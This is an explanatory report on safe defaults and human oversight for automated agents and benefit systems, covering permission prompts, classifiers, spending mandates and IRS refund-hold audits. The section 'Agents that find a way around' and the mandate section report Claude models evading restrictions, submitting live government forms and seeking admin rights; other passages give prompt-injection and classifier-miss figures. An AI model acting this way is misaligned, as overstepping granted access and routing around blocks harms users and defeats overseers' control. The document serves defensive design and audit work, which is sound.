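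Sometimes the irreversible step comes first. An agent moving the tenant's savings might begin by closing a fixed-rate account, and she could not get that rate back if the new bank then turned her down. An agent applying for a flat might give notice on her current home before the new landlord has accepted her. A designer can often avoid this by having the agent open the new account or secure the new flat first.

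An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 95% chance of success. Multiplying gives 86% for the whole task, but the true figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the steps fail together. It is 95% if they always do, for example because the only possible failure is a misread email that spoils all three. When Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence in the later steps.

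A good confidence estimate is useless if the agent ignores it, and the survey cites tests in which robots' control systems went ahead despite clear uncertainty. It is safer to fix some stopping points in advance, such as any payment to a new account, and keep them however confident the agent is. Low confidence can then add further stops.

The agent also has to ask a question the tenant can answer. She knows which of two bills she meant, but she probably doesn't know the landlord's new account number. Asking "Do you want to proceed?" makes it easy for her to say yes without checking. The agent can show her what to check by asking, "Your landlord's bank details changed on Tuesday. Have you confirmed this by ringing a number you already had?"

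### Four designs

Designers in late 2026 have four main ways to control what an agent does, and many products combine them.

| Design | How it treats the rent payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every action | The agent asks before each step, even opening an email | The tenant stops reading the questions |
| Confirm listed actions | The agent asks only before certain actions, such as paying a new account | The list may omit a harmful action |
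| Automatic classifier | A second piece of software checks each step and blocks those that look risky | It can miss harm that depends on what the tenant meant |
| Spending mandate | The bank allows payments within limits she set earlier | A mistaken payment may fall within the limits |

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers versions of the first three. Users can approve actions by hand or write rules that allow particular tools, block them or make the agent ask first. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that a rule blocking a tool applies in every mode, including one that skips most other checks. In automatic mode, the software applies the "block" and "ask" rules first. A classifier then looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

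The best figures on how these designs perform come from programmers approving computer commands. People may take more care over their own money, but a household payment can be harder to judge than a command that deletes files.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Whether they notice a dangerous command is a better test of how carefully they review prompts.

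Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

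The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But none of these concerns readily explains why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Repetition is the more likely cause, since each harmless prompt gives the user another reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

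Having a tired reviewer check commands after the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections are presumably about quality rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The tenant's agent could show her one short plan, "Move £150 from savings, then pay £400 to a new account ending 4417", with the new account highlighted. It would need to interrupt her again only if the plan changed or the payment needed a separate check.

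### When users switch the checks off

An agent that stops for approval before every step isn't much use. If the tenant has to approve each click, she might as well pay the rent herself, and the agent can't finish a long task overnight.

Users often respond by removing the checks. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, 25% of them would get through even if a reviewer caught every one in the other sessions. That is more than twice the 11% that the classifier missed in the tester study. A strict default can therefore protect people less than a more permissive one that they leave on. With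 a bank account, an impatient user could do something worse and give the agent her main password.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It reports that business users who adopted automatic checking complete about 25% more code changes. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Both comparisons may partly reflect who chose each mode and what work they were doing, so the controlled study is stronger evidence.

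### What automatic checks miss

How often a classifier misses harmful actions depends heavily on the test. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites earlier figures from Anthropic, whose classifier missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with invented examples. The miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic had seen some of the examples while making the improvements.

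Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much worse result from a test of an earlier version on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many risky changes never reached it because the agent made them by editing files.

These rates measure different things, and a test made up of ambiguous cases is bound to produce worse results than ordinary use. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or if the agent lacks context about the user's systems. Household requests are often unclear. If the tenant says "pay the council" while she is contesting a parking fine, the agent may pay the fine instead of her council tax. A classifier is unlikely to block the payment, because the recipient is genuine and the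 amount is normal.

A check on new payments does not stop an agent from raising the amount of an existing standing order, so the designer has to list every way money can leave the account.

Automatic checks also wrongly hold some actions, but apparently few. Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's figure of 0.4% of actions in real use. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 harmless steps a week would be wrongly stopped about twice, which most people would tolerate.

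Hidden instructions are another danger, since an agent that reads the tenant's email will also read whatever a criminal sends her. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checks on. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the checks had little room to improve the result.

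The same test provides better evidence of what a second check adds to a more vulnerable agent. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on, a drop of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, but a check that still lets about one attack in 17 succeed is not enough to be the only protection for someone's savings.

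### Agents that find a way around

Instructing an agent to stop whenever something blocks it works only if the model treats the block as a prohibition rather than a fault to get around. If a card payment for rent fails, for example, the agent could try the tenant's credit card next, which would pay the rent but leave her with a debt she never agreed to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models doing comparable things on real websites. In some cases, a model worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around a limit in its own web tool, or submitted sensitive forms it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

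The forms that Anthropic's AI agents submitted included 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, none of which officials processed, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents turned to the live site after practice versions failed to load. If so, the safe default would have been to do nothing when the practice versions failed. One application dates from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), so evidently no safeguard added after the first application stopped the rest.

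These examples show that a blocked agent may look for another route, so an instruction to stop isn't enough on its own. As part of its response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests, a limit outside the model that removes the route whatever the model decides. The examples are selected and come mostly from tests, so they can't show how often agents behave this way or how many cases a clearer instruction would have prevented.

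### Putting the limits in the account

For money, the equivalent is a spending mandate, a permission with limits that the user sets in advance and her bank or payment company enforces. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users digitally sign such limits so that shops and payment companies can check what the user authorised. The signature is evidence of that authorisation, but some system still has to refuse payments that exceed the limits.

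The tenant might set these limits:

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who the agent may pay | The landlord's existing account and the energy company |
| Largest single payment | £420 |
| Most it may pay in a month | £550 |
| Anything else | The bank holds the payment and asks her in its own app |

With this mandate, the bank holds the £400 even if the agent acts on the false email, because the new account isn't on the list. The monthly limit also stops the agent from paying the rent twice. The agent can mistakenly spend at most £550 in a month, and only on two recipients she chose.

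A mandate that limits an agent's spending protects the account holder only if the agent has no other way to reach the money. The agent should not hold the account's main password or be able to change its own limits. Anthropic reports that Claude, when it needed to set up read-only access to billing records, instead tried to create a role with full administrative control. A classifier caught the attempt, but designers can avoid relying on a classifier by giving the agent credentials that can't create such a role. The monthly limit should also cover the whole account, because two agents with separate £550 limits could together spend £1,100.

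The bank should ask the tenant directly rather than through the agent. If a hidden instruction has taken control of the agent, the agent may describe the payment to her falsely, and she would then approve a different payment from the one the bank is about to make.

A mandate is less effective against errors of judgment. It would let the agent pay an energy bill that the tenant is disputing, because the company and the amount are both within her limits. A classifier or a question at the planning stage is more likely to catch that mistake, though either could miss it. If the bank allows a cancellation window before it sends the payment, she has another chance to notice the mistake.

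Limits can also stop payments that should go ahead. If the rent rises from £400 to £430, the bank will hold the payment, and the tenant may be asleep or abroad when the question arrives. Claude Code switches to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, which works if somebody is there to approve. An agent working unattended also needs a deadline for the reply and a set action to take if none comes. If the tenant has not replied by the day before the rent is due, the agent could pay £400 to the landlord's existing account and leave the remaining £30 for her to decide.

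## Checking that the default works

A bank can enforce the tenant's spending limits perfectly, even if they stop payments she wanted to make. An agency's defaults can go wrong in the same way. Fault injection shows whether the software enters the intended state, but only an audit of real cases shows how that state affects people. For each action the system can take, an auditor can follow these steps:

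1. Read the default in the running system and compare it with the written policy.
2. Collect every hold from a set period, including those still open.
3. Work out how many holds were wrong, how long they lasted and whom they affected.
4. Check a random sample of the actions the system let through.
5. Follow a few cases from the first flag to the person's bank account, reading every letter the agency sent.
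6. Test whether reviewers notice a wrong recommendation.
7. Compare the results with limits that managers set before the audit, and report them to someone who can stop the system.

### The measures

Suppose the tenant's agency handled 100,000 payments of £400 last month. It held 2,000, and reviewers found that 1,200 of those should have gone ahead. An auditor then checked 753 of the 98,000 payments the system let through and found 15 that were wrong.

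| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of holds that were wrong | Wrong holds ÷ all settled holds | 60% |
| Share of rightful payments held | Wrong holds ÷ all rightful payments | 1.2% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | Wrong approvals in a random sample ÷ sample size | 2% |
| Median time held | The middle value when the wrong holds are in order of length | 1 day |
| 95th-percentile time held | The length that 95% of wrong holds do not exceed | 60 days |
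| Money withheld from rightful recipients | Sum of (amount × days held) over the wrong holds | 3.3 million pound-days |

A pound-day is £1 withheld for one day, so the last measure reflects both the size of a payment and the length of the delay. The first two rows describe the same 1,200 mistakes. An agency will prefer to publish the 1.2% and its critics will prefer the 60%, so an audit should report both.

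Each action needs its own table, because adding wrongly approved payments to wrongly approved suspensions produces a number that means nothing.

The auditor should also calculate every measure separately for groups such as regions, age bands and people who need an interpreter. The share of HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions that were wrong, for example, was much higher in Northern Ireland than in the national figures. Results for small groups need caution, because five wrong holds out of eight could easily be due to chance.

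### What an average hides

Of the agency's 1,200 wrong holds, 1,080 lasted one day and 120 lasted 60 days. A tenth of the households therefore went two months without the payment, and they accounted for 87% of the total waiting time. The average hold was 6.9 days, which looks tolerable but doesn't match any household's actual wait.

Leaving out open cases makes the figures look better still. If the agency counts only closed cases and the 120 long holds are still open when it reports, the average falls to one day. Closing some of the oldest cases the next month would then make performance seem to worsen. The agency can avoid this by reporting what share of holds were still open after 7, 30 and 60 days. To do this, it needs a record of when each hold began and ended, which HMRC lacked for its reinstated payments.

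### Tax refund holds in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, publishes enough about its holds to try these measures on a real system. The IRS holds a refund when its filters flag a tax return that a thief may have filed in someone else's name to collect the money. It releases some returns after checking its own records. For the rest, it asks the taxpayer by letter to confirm her identity and the return.

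The outcomes for 1 January to 18 April 2026 come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The service is an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers with problems.

| Outcome by 18 April 2026 | Returns |
|---|---|
| Selected by the filters | 2.6 million |
| Verified by the taxpayer | 887,000 |
| Released from IRS records without contacting the taxpayer | 269,000 |
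| Confirmed as identity theft | 59,000 |
| None of these yet | About 1.4 million |

Among the returns with an outcome, 95% were legitimate. Those legitimate returns made up only 44% of all the returns the filters selected. The remaining 1.4 million had no outcome yet, so the final share could be anywhere from 44% to 98%. Many of those taxpayers had probably only just received their letters, since the filing deadline was 15 April.

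Of the returns that IRS filters held in 2024, the most recent full year reported, 52% were honest, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS. The rate was 55% the year before and averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022, so the filters have improved, though they still hold more honest returns than dishonest ones. The IRS also released far more returns without involving the taxpayer in early 2026 than a year earlier, when it released only 24,000 that way.

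The holds can be worthwhile even at a 52% rate. In calendar year 2024 the IRS protected $4.2 billion and selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, 1.4% of all returns filed, so it protected $1,750 for each honest taxpayer held. Leaving aside staff costs, the programme was worthwhile if the average harm to those taxpayers was less than $1,750. A two-week delay would rarely do that much harm, but a delay of many months might, especially to a family that needed the refund for rent.

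Wrong approvals also hurt taxpayers, which strengthens the case for holding. If a thief's return gets through first, the real taxpayer has to prove she is the victim before she gets her refund. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counted more than 500,000 such victims waiting in April 2026, and cases took an average of 600 days to close. IRS officials told TIGTA that confirming an identity is less of a burden than this, which is true for people who can do it quickly.

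TIGTA found that the IRS posted a return to the taxpayer's account an average of 13 days after she confirmed her identity. That average excludes the time before she confirmed it, which TIGTA did not assess. In the 2023 filing season, taxpayers took an average of 52 days to answer a letter that gave them 30, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024). The two figures cover slightly different groups, but together they suggest that the 13 days are only about a fifth of the wait.

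Taxpayers spend some of that time trying to reach the IRS. The telephone line for people whose returns are on hold received 2.4 million calls in the 2026 season, and staff answered 19% of them. Most taxpayers confirm their identity online, but those who fail the online check may need to call.

The refund figures also understate the delays. About 1.1 million taxpayers, delayed for various reasons, got their 2026 refunds later than the IRS's normal processing time, after an average of 5.5 weeks. This average excludes people still waiting when the count ended and shorter delays, whose number the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) calls "significant but unknown".

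TIGTA also describes a change to one group of filters that shows why an auditor should examine the extra holds such changes produce. The IRS noticed more fraud among returns with a certain feature (redacted in the published audit) and stopped excluding those returns from some filters.

| Returns with the feature | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 78,000 | 263,000 | 185,000 |
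| Legitimate | 17,000 (22%) | 131,500 (50%) | 114,500 |
| Not shown to be legitimate | 61,000 | 131,500 | 70,500 |

Half of the returns selected in 2024 were legitimate, but among those added by the wider filter, about 62% were. The wider filter may still have been worthwhile if the fraudulent claims were large. Whoever approved it needed to see the 62% figure, because the overall figure includes returns that would have been held anyway.

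### The cases nobody checks

The records show whether a decision was right only in cases that somebody examined. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. When the tenant's agency holds a payment, a reviewer finds out whether the payment was wrong, but usually nobody checks the payments that go through, so wrong approvals are recorded as successes. If engineers train the next version of the software on those records, it will learn to approve the same kinds of wrong payment.

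Detention produces the opposite gap, because a court can see whether a person it released came back for the hearing but not whether a person it detained would have. The data therefore don't show which detentions were wrong.

The IRS has the same kind of gap when taxpayers never answer its letter. It presumes that a thief filed the return, keeps the refund and takes no further action, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024). If those returns are all counted as fraud, the false-detection rate is too low, because some of them came from legitimate taxpayers.

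The service tested the presumption with an experiment. It identified about 88,000 people who had never confirmed their 2020 returns but looked honest. For instance, their wages and tax matched their employers' records, and the filters had not stopped their refunds the following year. The service drew a random sample of nearly 4,000 of them and sent each two more letters offering help. Over 7% then confirmed their identity, compared with 3.1% of those who got no extra letters.

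The letters therefore prompted about 4% of recipients to claim money that the IRS had been treating as a thief's. We can infer little from this result about the 93% who still didn't respond. Some may have been thieves, and others may have moved or given up. A recorded message warning of a four-week wait for a call back probably also put people off. The 4% figure doesn't apply to everyone who ignores an IRS letter, because the IRS chose people who looked honest.

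Separately, the IRS archived 49,510 returns from the same tax year for lack of a reply, then found that they were legitimate. The taxpayers took an average of 18 months to confirm their identity. Among those paid, the average refund was $20,974 but the median was $2,194, so a few very large refunds raised the average, just as a few long waits can raise the average wait.

In replies published with the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund*, the IRS declined to send a second letter, pointing out that taxpayers can confirm their identity in several ways and that its refund-tracking tool now shows the hold. It also refused to "arbitrarily set the false detection rate at a certain percentage". The IRS is right about the rate, since the best figure depends on how much fraud there is and how long holds last. Its case against a second letter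 is weaker, because the experiment sent about 50 letters for each extra person who came forward, and the typical refund in that group was about $1,800.

To find wrong approvals, an agency has to check some payments that did not look suspicious. It should choose them at random from everything the system approved, and keep paying during the check so that the audit harms nobody. The reviewer should not know that the system approved the payment, or she may be inclined to agree.

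The number of payments to check depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% chance of landing within a margin *e* of the true share *s*, the sample size is roughly

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ e²

If the agency expects 2% of its approvals to be wrong and wants its estimate to be within one percentage point, it needs to review 753 payments (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0001). At £20 a review, that costs about £15,000. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 3,000. The agency needs a separate sample of this size for each group it wants to measure with the same precision.

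In the earlier example, the check of 753 payments found 15 wrong. At that rate, about 1,960 of the 98,000 approvals would be wrong, with a plausible range of about 980 to 2,940. The agency's holds had caught 800 wrong payments. Without the sample, the agency might have believed it was stopping nearly every wrong payment, when it was probably stopping about 29% of them.

A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the true error rate, roughly three divided by the sample size. If all 300 payments in a sample are correct, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 980 payments a month.

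### The reviewer's own default

All these measures assume that reviewers decide cases on the evidence. But a screen can push reviewers towards the software's answer by making it easier to agree than to disagree. ICE's detention tool did this when officers had to explain their decision only if they chose to release someone.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends cases for enforcement and other immigration action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool under freedom-of-information law and published its findings in 2024. The findings indicate that officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one.

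The department replied that the tool follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, that it helps staff prioritise their work, and that a person remains responsible for every decision. Even if all of that is true, officials may still accept recommendations they would have rejected if accepting and rejecting took the same effort. To settle the question, the department would need to publish how often officials disagree with the tool and how often they are right when they do.

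Asking officials to explain why they disagree with the software discourages them from ignoring good evidence on a whim, and the explanations can show engineers where the tool fails. But suppose the tenant's reviewer decides 20 cases a day and each explanation takes ten minutes. Disagreeing five times takes her 50 minutes, about as long as deciding two cases, and a manager who watches only her output will think she is slow. A fairer screen has a field for a short reason whether she agrees or disagrees. For an adverse action, it can also have her record her own view before she sees the recommendation.

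As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. The auditor can test them by adding invented cases with recommendations that are clearly wrong:

detection rate = wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects ÷ wrong recommendations planted

If a reviewer agrees with the software 97% of the time and rejects 45 of 50 planted errors, her agreement is reassuring. If she rejects only seven of the 50, she adds little protection. The planted errors should look like ordinary work and arrive throughout the day, since attention may fade by the afternoon.

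Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, examined human oversight of the software that American agencies use to run public benefits. They drew on existing research and a workshop with officials, advocates, technical experts and people who receive benefits. They define oversight as actual power to intervene, including by changing, suspending or ending a system. They say reviewers need time and support to overturn the system's decisions, and agencies should give this work to dedicated staff whose jobs are designed for it. They also want agencies to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task at all, and to involve recipients in that choice.

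For an auditor, their most important finding is that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight suit benefits decisions or what training reviewers need, so they advise agencies to monitor whatever approach they choose. They also state that oversight improves outcomes, but the article they cite, by the scholar Ben Green, argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight such policies require. An agency that relies on reviewers as its main safeguard should therefore have its own evidence that they catch errors.

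### What the law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

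Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends largely on whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. An official who clicks "accept" on every case adds no judgment to the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else.

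British benefit claimants had the same right, but Counsel, a magazine for barristers, pointed out in 2025 that an agency could dispute whether a decision was solely automated. Since February 2026, Britain has allowed most solely automated decisions, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Social Security Act 1998 also lets computers make benefit decisions, on the presumption that a person is responsible for how they operate.

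The EU's AI Act deals more directly with defaults. It classes as high-risk many AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits. Three of its provisions matter most here:

- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to override the output and, where appropriate, use a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".
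- Article 15 requires the system to be resilient to errors and faults, and mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one possible means.
- Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator.

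These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 under the Act. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The AI Act doesn't specify the safe state for each action, so the designer still has to choose it. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed formula, so the Act probably wouldn't have covered it. The GDPR, however, covers automated decisions no matter how simple the software is.

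### When to pause, and who decides

Managers should agree on the warning signs before launch, because once a system is saving money they will be tempted to explain each one away. The tenant's agency might use these:

| Warning sign | What the agency pauses |
|---|---|
| Suspensions reach twice the normal daily number | New suspensions |
| More than 5% of holds pass their time limit | New holds, except where there is strong evidence of theft |
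| One group's share of wrong holds is far above the average | Holds on that group that rely on the same data |
| Many letters come back, or most people don't reply | Any adverse action based on silence |
| Reviewers miss more than half of the planted errors | Adverse actions that rely on their review |
| Nobody can say how many people a fault has affected | The action that the fault affects |

The numbers are starting points. A seasonal rise or a change in the law can trigger a false alarm, so each pause needs a quick investigation and a decision within, say, two working days.

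The staff on duty must be able to order a pause themselves, because a problem they notice can take months to reach senior managers, as it did with New Zealand's energy payments. If a contractor runs the software, the contract must require the contractor to stop it at any hour if the agency's duty manager says so.

Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. A named senior official should approve the restart after seeing what went wrong, how many people it affected and whether they have their money back. That official should not be the person responsible for the system's savings target. An auditor who finds a warning sign that managers have ignored should be able to report it directly to the same official and be entitled to a written answer.

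An unnecessary pause is often cheap. If the agency normally ends 40 benefits a day, each worth £400 a month, pausing all terminations for two days costs it at most about £2,100, even if every termination was correct.
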